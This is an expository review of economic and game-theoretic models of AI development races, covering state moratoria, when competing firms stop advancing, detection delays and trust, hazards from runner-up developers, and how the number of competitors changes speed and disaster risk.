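Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would both choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant domain. Each state either races, with a safety of 0.85, or pauses, with a safety of 1. The 15 percent risk from racing draws on surveys of AI researchers. The payoffs are, as before, 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a disaster. The chance of winning follows the same kind of curve as in the previous model, with σ, the importance of luck, replacing 1/m. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability.

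Take a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1. State A leads state B by 0.2.

- If both pause, A wins with a probability of 88 percent and B with 12 percent. B's expected payoff is 0.12.
- If only B races, it closes the gap to 0.05 and wins with a probability of 38 percent. Its expected payoff is 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.32 − 0.057C.

B therefore joins the pause if C is at least 3.6, meaning that it thinks a disaster is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A would rather pause as long as B does, even if C were 0, because A will probably win anyway and racing would add a 15 percent risk of disaster to that victory.

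The same calculation for other gaps, including what each state does if its rival races, gives these ranges of C:

| Gap | Both race | Only B races | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates when the states are nearly level, but their formulas only partly support this. A mutual pause is possible at a much lower C between level states than between unequal ones, but up to a C of 8.9 it depends on trust, because each state would race if it expected the other to. With a gap of 0.2, B must fear disaster more before it will pause, but at that point A pauses whatever B does, so the pause no longer depends on trust.

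A pause is easier when luck matters more or the prize is smaller. With the gap at 0.2, doubling σ lowers the C that B requires for a pause from 3.6 to 1.6, while reducing W to 0.7 lowers it to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one state always wins unless there is a disaster, so σ measures only how much luck affects which state wins.

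Even when both states "pause", the model produces a winner, so pausing here means developing with complete caution. This matters for an objection in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which argues that fear of a shared catastrophe can't stop a race already under way. If the rival will deploy its system anyway, a state faces the same harm from the disaster whether it waits or deploys, so that harm doesn't affect its decision.

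The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens to a state that holds back. In the example, A still has a 62 percent chance of winning if it pauses while B races, and its victory would be safe, so pausing makes disaster less likely. If a pause meant certain defeat, A's choice wouldn't affect the risk from B's system, C would cancel out as Tan says, and A would race. An actual moratorium, which stops a state's development altogether, seems closer to Tan's assumption, at least if it lasts long enough for the rival to finish.

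*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the Roussel paper, argues from the model that pausing need not be against states' interests, but doesn't predict that they will pause. The numerical case supports that argument, provided that a cautious state can still win.

### What a third state would change

With two states, there is only one gap, and a pact between them covers everyone. If a third state joins at 0.75, just behind B, then B trails A but leads the newcomer, so it has reasons both to gamble and to be careful. A and B can also no longer secure a pause by themselves.

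Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more states, and extending their formula supports this. For equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the C needed for each state to join a pause by all the others rises from 1.6 with two states to 2.5 with three and 3.7 with ten. This is because each state has a smaller chance of winning if everyone pauses, so it gives up less by racing.

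Stafford and colleagues solved a three-state version of their model. One leader with two states behind it is safest if enmity is low or crude technology is ineffective, and a three-way tie is safest if enmity is high and crude technology is highly effective. Between these cases, the safest arrangement can be two states tied for the lead with one behind, which can't arise in a two-state model.

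## When to stop, if only the leader creates risk

In the models of two states, neither side can respond to a rival's pause by pausing too. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms watch each other during the race, so one firm's decision to stop may lead the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh begin with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked if he would support pausing provided all his competitors did the same, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh use their model to study when firms with these preferences would stop without such an agreement.

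The two firms start at the same capability level and advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The hazard depends only on the leader's level. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears but their profits continue.

In the model, firms that are still racing are always exactly level, so the only possible runner-up is a firm that has already stopped. The model therefore can't represent a close rival that is still trying to catch up.

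### The stopping rule

Suppose B has stopped and only A is still advancing. A earns a profit of π per year and discounts the future at rate r, so stopping now is worth π/r. If A instead continues for a short time dt, it earns π dt in the meantime and raises its later profits by a proportion g dt. But it also loses everything with probability λ dt, where λ is the hazard. Its payoff is then

π dt + (1 − r dt − λ dt)(1 + g dt) × π/r.

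Multiplying this out and dropping the tiny terms in dt² gives

π/r + (g − λ) dt × π/r.

So A should continue as long as g, the proportional gain in profit from advancing, is greater than the hazard, and stop once it isn't. If A's profit is 100 a year and r is 0.1, stopping is worth 1,000. With a g of 0.5 and a hazard of 0.3, another week of development adds about 10 to that value, while the risk of disaster subtracts about 6, so A should continue.

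The discount rate r drops out because the profit A earns while it continues exactly makes up for the delay. When a lone firm stops therefore depends on how fast its profits would grow and how likely it is to lose them, not on how patient it is.

### How far the race can go

The first section's contest for shares of a prize shows where this rule leads. With prize growth β and steepness γ, the gain from advancing there was

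g = β + γ × (the rival's share).

The hazard at level t is λ₀e^(κt). With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, it starts at 0.2 per year and doubles about every 21 months.

When the firms are level, each has half the prize, so g is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Imagine a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. It expects to pull ahead and gain market share, so it continues until the hazard reaches 0.8, at

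t = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 ≈ 3.47.

This firm is always too optimistic, because its rival keeps pace and it never gains the extra share it expects. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see immediately when another firm stops, the frontier never goes beyond this level in any equilibrium.

They also find a lower bound, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left level 0. The rival's share is then 1/(e^t + 1), and the gain equals the hazard when

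0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4t),

which gives t ≈ 1.91. The frontier can't end up lower than this, because the last firm to stop always faces a rival at level 0 or above, and a stronger rival increases the gain from advancing. Fudenberg and Koh call the firm in this calculation a monopolist, although its rival still has 13 percent of the prize when it stops.

The hazard accumulated by level t is (λ(t) − λ₀)/κ. This is 0.57 at the lower bound, which gives a 44 percent chance of disaster, and 1.5 at the upper bound, which gives a 78 percent chance.

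Both are worse than what the firms would choose together. If they always advance side by side, neither gains share, and profits grow only at the rate β = 0.3. Two firms that could commit to a common stopping point would therefore choose 1.01, where the chance of disaster is 22 percent. In every equilibrium, the firms continue well past 1.01.

The excess comes entirely from the contest for shares. If γ is 0, the firms' shares don't depend on who is ahead, so both bounds fall to 1.01 and the firms stop where they would have agreed to stop. If γ is 4, the upper bound rises to 6.11 and the lower bound falls to 1.24. The lower bound falls because, with γ this high, a firm far ahead already has nearly the whole prize and has little left to win from its rival.

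A technology that is more dangerous from the start can lead to less risk overall, because the firms respond by stopping much earlier. Doubling λ₀ to 0.4 lowers the upper bound from 3.47 to 1.73, and the chance of disaster by that point falls from 78 to 63 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh write that the two bounds are close in several of their examples. They are close when firms compete by selling the same product and capability only lowers their costs. In one such case, the bounds are 0.51 and 0.59. They are further apart in the contest for shares, where they correspond to a 44 and a 78 percent chance of disaster.

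### Why nobody wants to stop first

Below the upper bound, a firm that sees its rival stop continues alone until its own gain no longer exceeds the hazard. The table shows what happens if one firm stops first at various levels, with r = 0.1. Payoffs are expected values at the start of the race, in multiples of a firm's initial annual profit.

| First firm stops at | Second firm stops at | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff | Chance of disaster |
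|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 2.1 | 16.9 | 44% |
| 2 | 2.79 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 64% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 74% |
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 78% |

A firm that stops early makes the world safer, but its rival gets most of the benefit. The first firm's payoff rises the longer it waits, so it waits until 3.47, where its rival will stop with it. Both firms would have been better off if neither had started, which would have given each a payoff of 10, or if they had stopped together at 1.01, which would have given each about 10.5.

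More generally, Fudenberg and Koh show that either both firms stop together at the upper bound, or they stop at different times, both short of it. They can't stop together at a lower level, because a firm that expected its rival to stop there would want to go a little further and take the lead.

With the other values as above, their calculations show the firms stopping separately once γ exceeds about 1.8. In a steep contest, a firm that pulls ahead will soon have most of the prize and little reason to continue. If γ is 2, for example, the upper bound is 4.68, with a 94 percent chance of disaster. But if one firm stops at 2, the other goes only to 2.83, and the chance of disaster is 65 percent. A firm that accepts second place can end the danger much sooner, and in a steep enough contest this is worth the lost profits.

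### How one stop leads to another

The proof of the upper bound works backwards from the last firm still racing. In the example, with A and B both at 3.47, it goes as follows.

1. Suppose A has stopped and B is alone. B's rival has at most half the prize, so B's gain from advancing is at most 0.8. The hazard is already 0.8 and would rise further, so B stops immediately.
2. Now suppose both are still racing and A considers stopping. A knows that B will see it stop, will then be alone, and will therefore stop too. By stopping, A can end the danger and keep half the prize.
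3. If A continues instead, the best it can hope for is that B stays at 3.47 while A pulls ahead. But even then the gain would not be worth the hazard. If B also continues, A's position is worse still.
4. A therefore stops. B can reason in the same way, so neither goes past 3.47.

A unilateral stop by A works here because it changes what its rival, B, wants to do. A only needs B to notice the stop, and doesn't need a promise from B or a way to punish it.

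In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh extend the argument to any number of firms. If one of three firms stops at the upper bound, the other two see it stop. Each of them knows that if it stops too, the last firm will see this and prefer to stop. Reasoning backward from the last firm's choice shows that all three stop at once. The same reasoning works for n firms, because each stop leaves a smaller group facing the same problem.

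The upper bound may change, however. If three equal firms compete for the prize, each still has two thirds of it to win from the others, and the bound in the example rises from 3.47 to 3.94. A longer chain is also more fragile in practice, because every firm has to see when others stop, understand its own interests and trust the firms after it to do the same, and one firm that doesn't believe in the danger is enough to break the chain.

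The argument also depends on stops being permanent. If firms could start again, threats to resume could keep a race going beyond the bound. Fudenberg and Koh allow such reversible pauses in their later paper. The figure of 3.47 is calculated as if all danger ends with the last stop, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that half the danger in a full-speed race comes simply from having capable systems in use. Finally, in the model a lone firm faces the same hazard as two firms side by side, which would not be true if runners-up were dangerous too.

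### When news travels slowly

If a real company stopped training larger models, its rivals might not be sure of it for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The *detection rate*, ω, measures transparency, and the average delay is 1/ω. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has stopped or is still racing.

To isolate the effect of delay, they use a simpler profit function, e^(αx − βy), where x is the firm's own level, y is its rival's, and β measures how much a rival's progress reduces the firm's profit. The gain from advancing is always α, and the hazard is a constant λ greater than α. A lone firm would therefore always stop, and with perfect transparency both firms stop at the start.

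Their example has r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. (These values break a condition they state for this part of the model, that r exceed α − β, but the hazard is high enough to keep all the payoffs finite.) In multiples of a firm's current annual profit, the main outcomes are worth:

- 1/r = 10 if both firms stop now;
- 1/(r + λ − α + β) ≈ 1.18 if both race until disaster;
- 1/(r + λ + β) ≈ 0.74 if one stops and the other never finds out.

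If one firm stops and its rival races on until it gets the news, the first firm's payoff lies somewhere between 0.74 and 10, depending on the delay:

0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35).

This is more than 1.18 if ω is above 1/15. Below that rate, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, because neither gains by stopping alone. Both stopping at the start is also an equilibrium, but nothing in the model ensures that they would.

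A detection rate of 1/15 means an average delay of 15 years, which is a very lenient requirement. With a hazard of 1 per year, the news would reach the rival before disaster only about once in 16 times. Stopping is still worth the gamble because mutual safety is worth more than eight times as much as the race. In general, the threshold is

rα/(λ − α + β),

so firms need faster news when they are impatient or gain a lot from advancing, and can manage with slower news when the danger is greater. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the average delay could be no more than seven years.

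Above the threshold, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but not necessarily right away. Each would like the other to stop first, because the second to stop can advance a little further while its rival stands still. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

Fast detection keeps the wait short. If detection takes a week on average, being second is worth only about 0.14 years' profit more than being first, and each developer loses about that much for every week both keep racing, so it makes little sense to hold out for long. The paper's guarantee is looser because it has to cover every equilibrium. With these values, it limits the average overshoot to about five months if detection takes a week and about 15 days if it takes a day. Five months is a long time at a hazard of 1 per year, so even an average detection time of a week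 doesn't guarantee a safe outcome.

### When firms doubt each other

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm may be "crazy", meaning that it never stops. This could describe a company whose leaders are convinced there is no danger. *Trust* is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can then stop in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows once it finds out. Or both can stop at the same moment, for instance on a date that everyone expects, without waiting to see what the other does. A firm considering stopping first may prefer to race on, because if its rival is crazy, stopping would leave it behind and gain it nothing. A firm that is supposed to stop on a common date may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

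With the same values as before and an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

- If the chance that a rival is rational is below 8.7 percent, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, rational firms may stop together at the start, but there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever stops. Neither firm is willing to go first.
- Above 17.4 percent, a firm would rather stop first than race forever against a rival that won't move until it does. Racing forever is then no longer a certain outcome in any equilibrium. If the chance is 50 percent, two rational firms both race forever at most 4.4 percent of the time.

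Faster news makes it easier to stop first but harder to stop together. For each option, the table shows how likely it must be that the rival is rational before stopping is worthwhile.

| Average delay | Stopping together | Stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

As the delay shortens, the second column falls because a rational rival follows sooner, and the first rises because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Suppose both firms are due to stop today, and one considers racing on until it hears that the other has stopped. If its rival is crazy, it gains about 0.44 years' profit by not having stopped alone, however long news takes. If its rival is rational, it loses by prolonging the danger needlessly, about 5.9 years' profit when news takes four years on average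 but only 3.1 when it takes one. With quicker proof, more firms would rather wait for it, and if both wait, neither stops.

Suppose two firms each believe there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is rational. With an average delay of four years, they can stop together. If the delay falls below about 2.3 years, they no longer can, and both race until disaster. It becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first only when the delay falls below about 6.7 months. A modest improvement in monitoring that leaves the delay between those two thresholds therefore removes the only safe equilibrium without creating another.

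The effect arises when firms trust each other very little. With an 8.3 percent chance of a rational rival, each firm is almost sure that its rival will never stop. The thresholds are this low because the hazard in the example is so high that even a small chance of mutual safety is worth a lot. If the hazard were 0.55, just above the gain of 0.5, firms facing a two-year delay would need about a 44 percent chance of a rational rival for stopping first to be worthwhile, and an even higher chance for stopping together.

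It also matters whether the doubts are justified. If the chance that each firm is rational really is 8.3 percent, both are rational in fewer than one race in 100. In all the others, at least one firm never stops, and disaster comes however good the monitoring is. Even at 50 percent, three races in four include a crazy firm. So if some developers truly won't stop, building trust among the rest does little when only the leader creates risk, because one firm that keeps advancing can sustain the danger alone.

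The case for building trust is much stronger if developers merely suspect each other of being reckless. Two rational firms could then race to disaster because each wrongly believes the other would never stop. Better monitoring of whether a rival has stopped may not correct that belief in time, since a firm waiting for proof looks exactly like one that will never stop.

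## What changes if runners-up create risk too

The argument that a firm will stop if its rival does assumes that only the leader creates risk. When A stops at the upper bound, B faces the same hazard as before and has no reason to go on. In the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask what would happen if the hazard depended on every firm's capability level, so that a second firm near the frontier mattered almost as much as the leader. A firm that stopped would then make racing safer for the firms that continued. They conjecture that "stopping first might embolden one's competitors to race for longer".

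Fudenberg and Koh don't prove this conjecture, and nobody seems to have proved or refuted it since. In their follow-up paper eight weeks later, the hazard again depends on the frontier alone.

### The step that fails

The proof of the upper bound starts with a firm that is racing alone. In the contest for shares, the firm stops at level 3.47, where its gain from advancing and the hazard are both 0.8. If two firms, A and B, each create half of the hazard, A's stopping cuts the hazard to 0.4. That is half of what B gains by advancing, so B continues to about level 4.40.

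The rest of the proof depends on this step. If B keeps racing, A loses market share and still faces a risk of disaster, so the argument for A stopping at 3.47 no longer holds.

The step fails only if the remaining hazard is lower than the gain. In the earlier slow-news example, the hazard was a constant 1 and the gain was 0.5. If A's exit removed 40 percent of the hazard, B would still face 0.6 and would stop as before. If it removed 60 percent, B would face 0.4 and would never stop, because the hazard doesn't grow.

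The closest thing to a formal result is in an online appendix, where Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise with the number of firms still racing, while a firm that has stopped adds nothing. They show that the chain of stops works again, but at a later point, where the gain for level firms equals the hazard that a single firm creates. Even a lone firm would stop at that point, so the others can reason backwards as before. No equilibrium goes past it, however many firms there are. This limit is higher than the one for leader-only risk with the same total hazard, but that doesn't prove that firms race for longer, since they might all stop well short of it.

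### An emboldened rival

This illustrative example doesn't come from the paper. Each firm's profit is e^(0.5x − 0.25y), where x is its own level and y is its rival's, so the gain from advancing is always 0.5. While both firms race, the hazard at level t is 0.1e^(0.4t), and each firm contributes half of it.

Suppose A stops. If its exit left the hazard unchanged, B would stop where

0.1e^(0.4t) = 0.5, or t = ln(5)/0.4 ≈ 4.02.

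If its exit halves the hazard, B stops where

0.05e^(0.4t) = 0.5, or t = ln(10)/0.4 ≈ 5.76.

The hazard B creates between these two levels adds up to (0.5 − 0.25)/0.4 = 0.625, which is a 46 percent chance of disaster.

If A accounts for less of the hazard, B has less reason to go on:

| Share of the hazard that ends when A stops | B stops at | Chance of disaster after 4.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.02 | 0% |
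| 10% | 4.29 | 12% |
| 25% | 4.74 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.76 | 46% |

### Why neither firm stops first

These figures cover only B's choice once A has stopped. They aren't a solution to the full game, because A can foresee what B will do and may decide not to stop. With a discount rate of 0.1 and equal shares of the hazard, the payoffs at level 4.02 are as follows, in multiples of a firm's annual profit at that level.

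| What the firms do | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at 4.02 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| A stops at 4.02, B continues to 5.76 | 3.95 | 12.56 |
| Both continue to 5.76 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

When only the leader creates risk, each firm at 4.02 wants to stop if the other does, so the firms only have to coordinate. When runners-up create risk too, each firm does better by continuing, whether or not its rival stops, although both would be better off if both stopped. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, which is harder to escape than a coordination problem. A joint stop at 4.02 would need a penalty worth more than 2.56 years' profit for any firm that broke it. Amodei thought this kind of enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

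These payoffs are simple enough that the whole game can be solved. If B will race to 5.76 in any case, A adds only its own half of the hazard, 0.05e^(0.4t), by continuing to race. That is less than the gain of 0.5 until A also reaches 5.76. The same is true for B, so both race to 5.76 and stop. The chance of disaster over the whole race is 89 percent, compared with 63 percent if both had stopped at 4.02.

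In this equilibrium, neither firm stops early, because each expects that doing so would embolden its rival. Learning sooner whether the rival has stopped wouldn't make either firm stop earlier, because until 5.76 each wants to continue either way.

The solution assumes that both firms create the same hazard, that each sees immediately when the other stops, and that the gain from advancing never changes. In the contest for shares, however, B's gain shrinks as it pulls ahead, so how far B goes depends on when A stops. The example therefore supports the conjecture in one case but does not settle it in general.

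### Why a dangerous runner-up also favours a joint stop

In the example, two racing firms together create the same hazard that the leader would create alone under leader-only risk. But a dangerous runner-up might add to the leader's hazard. Suppose a lone firm creates a hazard of 0.1e^(0.4t) and two firms together create twice that. A lone firm then stops at t = 4.02, and by the same reasoning as before, both racing firms stop there too. The race doesn't last longer than it would under leader-only risk, but the chance of disaster rises from 63 to 86 percent.

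Dangerous runners-up lengthen a race compared with one in which the leader alone creates the same total hazard, but not compared with one in which the runners-up are simply harmless.

The extra danger makes an agreement more valuable. When both firms advance together, their profits grow at a rate of only 0.25, because each firm's progress hurts the other. Two firms that could commit to a common stopping point would choose 2.29 if their combined hazard were 0.1e^(0.4t), and 0.56 if it were twice as high. Without an agreement, the second pair would still race to 4.02, because the added danger gives neither firm a reason to stop earlier on its own.

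If most of the danger comes from having two firms in the race, one firm may also benefit from stopping alone. Suppose that 80 percent of the original hazard, 0.1e^(0.4t), disappears when either firm leaves. If A expects B to continue, A should race only until that 80 percent reaches 0.5, at t = 4.58. B then continues alone until t = 8.05. A's exit makes B much bolder, but A should still leave because staying would put its own future profits at too much risk. Sabotage between rivals might be a danger of this kind, since it requires two firms.

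Rivals may also respond to restraint by slowing down. In Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a catastrophe can start at any lab, and when one lab slows down, the others partly match its slowdown. Danger from runners-up is therefore not enough by itself to produce the effect that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

### Close rivals and larger groups

The appendix result assumes that a firm stops adding to the hazard as soon as it stops racing, even though its technology is still level with the frontier at that point. If the hazard depends on the capability profile and A stops racing, A's contribution should shrink only as B moves ahead.

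Suppose A stops at 4.02 and the hazard stays at 0.1e^(0.4t) until B is ahead by some distance, then halves. All danger still ends if B stops. If B continues, it must get through a stretch where the hazard exceeds its gain before it reaches one where the gain is larger again. With a discount rate of 0.1, continuing is worthwhile for B if the distance is less than about 0.8. If the distance is greater, B stops at once, so A can safely stop first.

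The race is easier to end if the runner-up remains dangerous even when it is well behind. But if a small lead is enough to make the runner-up harmless, the survivor has an additional reason to advance, because pulling ahead reduces the danger it faces.

With more than two firms, the outcome again depends on how the total hazard changes with their number. If n firms share a total of 0.1e^(0.4t) equally, a lone firm creates only one nth of it, and the limit is

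ln(5n)/0.4.

This is 5.76 for two firms, 6.77 for three and 9.78 for ten. In the example, the firms race to the limit because each compares its gain of 0.5 with its own share of the hazard. If one of ten firms exits, only a tenth of the danger goes away, so the exit does little to either embolden or stop the other nine.

If each firm instead creates a risk of 0.05e^(0.4t) regardless of how many others there are, the limit stays at 5.76 for any number of firms. Adding a third firm then doesn't lengthen the race, but it raises the chance of disaster from 89 to 97 percent.

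### When the danger outlasts the race

In the cases so far, the danger ends once nobody is racing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider lasting risk, a form of state risk in which the hazard remains permanently. Its level again depends only on how far the most advanced firm has progressed.

A firm that stops for good now has to discount its future profits for the continuing danger as well as for time. If its annual profit is π, the discount rate is r and the hazard is λ, stopping is worth π/(r + λ) instead of π/r. Continuing for a short time dt has two effects on this value:

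- Later profits rise by a proportion g dt, as before.
- The hazard rises permanently by λ′ dt, where λ′ is its rate of growth as capability advances. This lowers the value by a proportion λ′/(r + λ) dt.

The firm bears the current hazard whether it stops or not, so that hazard is no longer a cost of continuing. A lone firm should therefore stop once

g ≤ λ′/(r + λ).

Under this rule, firms stop because the hazard is growing, not because it is high. If the hazard is 0.8 per year and never changes, λ′ is zero and firms never stop, even though disaster is likely within a year. In the worked example, the hazard grows by a factor of e^(0.4) for each unit of capability, which keeps the right-hand side of the rule below 0.4. The gain is 0.5, so if that hazard continued after the race ended, firms would keep racing until disaster.

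A higher level of danger can even prolong the race. Suppose the hazard is c + 0.1e^(0.8t), where c is a constant background risk, and again let g = 0.5 and r = 0.1. The table shows where a lone firm stops.

| Background risk c | If danger ends with the race | If danger is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 1.50 |

If background risk ends with the race, it gives the firm another reason to stop. If the risk is permanent, the firm can't escape it by stopping, and the more severe it is, the less future profit the firm has to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It suggests that convincing developers the situation is already very dangerous could backfire, unless they also believe further progress would make it much worse.

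Fudenberg and Koh mention in a footnote that runners-up might remain dangerous after they stop, but they don't solve a model with both features. Combining them can reverse the conjecture. In another illustration, suppose each firm creates a hazard of 0.05e^(0.8t) at its own level t, and that hazard continues after the firm stops. B then stops at level 2.01 if A stops at 0, but continues to 2.88 if A stops at 1.73. B stops earlier when A does because its future is safer, so it has more to lose.

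### Which real dangers fit the conjecture

The conjecture thus needs a danger that grows with the number of capable developers and shrinks when one of them stops.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Fudenberg and Koh's starkest example is an unknown threshold beyond which AI rapidly improves itself. If the threshold is the same for every developer, this example fits the assumption that only the leader creates risk. But if the danger depends on how each developer trains and tests its systems, runners-up add to it too.

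*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. The effect of a stop then depends heavily on which developer stops. One that stops out of concern for safety is probably among the more careful, so its exit may remove little of the danger and embolden rivals less. In the worked example, if the developer that stops accounts for 10 percent of the hazard, its rival continues only to 4.29 instead of 5.76.

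*Misuse*, such as using a model to help build a weapon, also plausibly grows with the number of developers. A malicious user needs only one sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards, and each additional developer near the frontier is another chance to find one. If the leader's model is already easy to misuse, a second such model adds less risk. A developer that stops training new models can keep selling its existing ones, so stopping may not reduce this danger.

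*Theft of models* depends on each developer's security. If three developers each had an independent 5 percent chance per year of losing a frontier model to thieves, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 14 percent. A runner-up adds to this risk only if it is fairly close to the leader, because a thief gains little from a model that is far behind. But thieves can still steal a developer's stored models long after it has stopped building better ones.

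Misuse and theft therefore fit the first half of the conjecture better than the second. These risks grow with the number of capable developers, but they remain when one developer stops, so stopping makes the others only a little safer. Accidents during development fit both halves if accidents at different developers are largely independent. That is uncertain, since developers who use similar methods may share the same flaws. If they do, the first developer to reach a new capability level takes most of the risk, and it may be reasonable to assume, as an approximation, that only the leader creates risk.

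## How the number of developers changes speed and risk

In two models from 2026, adding competitors usually makes an AI race both faster and more dangerous. In one, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the other, labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. An earlier model by one of the same economists gives the opposite result, and the difference depends on how much of the danger each developer counts as its own.

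### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to get there first, but has less left for safety. A disaster harms every firm, whichever one causes it. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more on speed in total, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

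A small example, which doesn't come from the paper, shows how this can happen. Each of n firms spends a share y of its resources on speed. Its chance of being first is proportional to its spending on speed, and its AGI causes a disaster with probability y. The first firm to build a safe AGI gets 1 and the others get 0, but if there is a disaster, every firm gets −1.

Suppose the firms have equal resources, don't mind waiting and have all chosen the same y. One firm now considers raising its share by a small amount ε.

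- Its chance of being first rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²y). Being first is worth 1 − y more than losing, so it gains ε(n − 1)(1 − y)/(n²y).
- Its own AGI becomes more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the firm is first, which has a probability of 1/n, and a disaster then costs it both the prize and the harm. It loses 2ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal at

y = (n − 1)/(3n − 1),

which is 20 percent for two firms, 25 percent for three and 31 percent for ten. Going from two firms to four halves the loss, because a firm is half as likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. But at a given y the gain falls by only a quarter, because the firm also has more rivals to take the prize from.

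The next table adds a discount rate of 10 percent a year to represent impatience. It assumes that AGI would take one year on average if the industry put all its resources into speed.

| Firms | Disaster risk | Average time to AGI | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6.9 years | 0.71 |
| 2 | 22% | 4.5 years | 0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 4 | 26% | 3.8 years | −0.08 |
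| 10 | 29% | 3.4 years | −0.22 |

### Racing when AGI has negative expected value

The last column changes sign at three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number in their model, above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

When four firms race, each expects a payoff of about −0.06, discounted to the start of the race. If none of them raced, AGI would never arrive and each would get 0. But no firm quits, because one that dropped out alone would expect about −0.18. It would give up its chance of the prize, and the other three could still cause a disaster.

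In an account of the research published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), the economists use this result to explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. The result could also explain why these executives call for regulation, because a firm that wouldn't slow down alone may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone.

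Tan calls a similar outcome the "suicide region", where competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible despite expected losses, and suggests private liability as a deterrent. This seems promising because liability falls on the firm at fault, so a firm can avoid it by holding back, even though it can't avoid a disaster that a rival causes. But a firm can't pay damages after a disaster that destroys it, so the deterrent has to come from damages for smaller accidents or penalties for deploying without approval.

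### Extra resources, mergers and public projects

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers disaster risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In the example, doubling each firm's resources lowers the risk from 22.1 to 21.4 percent with two firms and raises it from 26.5 to 26.8 percent with four.

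These changes are small and come from firms' impatience. If AGI is worth having, impatience pushes firms towards speed. Extra resources shorten the wait, so firms can spend a larger share on safety. If AGI is bad for the firms on balance, impatience makes them want to delay it, because a later disaster matters less to them than an early one. Extra resources then mean that AGI will come soon whatever a single firm does, so each firm has less reason to hold back.

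A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer can be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In the example, merging four firms into two without changing their total resources cuts the risk from 26 to 22 percent, and merging them into one cuts it to 14 percent.

A firm can also benefit from committing to a slower pace, because its rivals respond by slowing down. With two firms in the example, one might commit to spending 20 percent on speed instead of 22. The other then reduces its share very slightly, and both are better off, though the firm that made no commitment gains more. If the first firm commits to 10 percent, it ends up worse off than with no commitment. A firm acting in its own interest would therefore commit to slowing down only a little.

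The last proposal is a government project that puts safety first. Suppose it competes with the two private firms, has the same resources as each, and devotes 10 percent of them to speed. The overall risk falls from 22 to 21 percent because the careful project may win. But the private firms become slightly less careful because they face another competitor. If the project instead replaces a third private firm, the other two become more careful, and the overall risk falls from 25 to 21 percent. The case for a public project is therefore stronger if it keeps a private competitor out.

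None of this accounts for the power a merged company would have. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, hopes that the main AI companies will roughly tie for first place in a highly competitive market. A tie is the most dangerous outcome in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but accidents are the only risk in that model, so a monopoly naturally looks safer. Someone who mainly fears a single company's dominance has reason to want close rivals.

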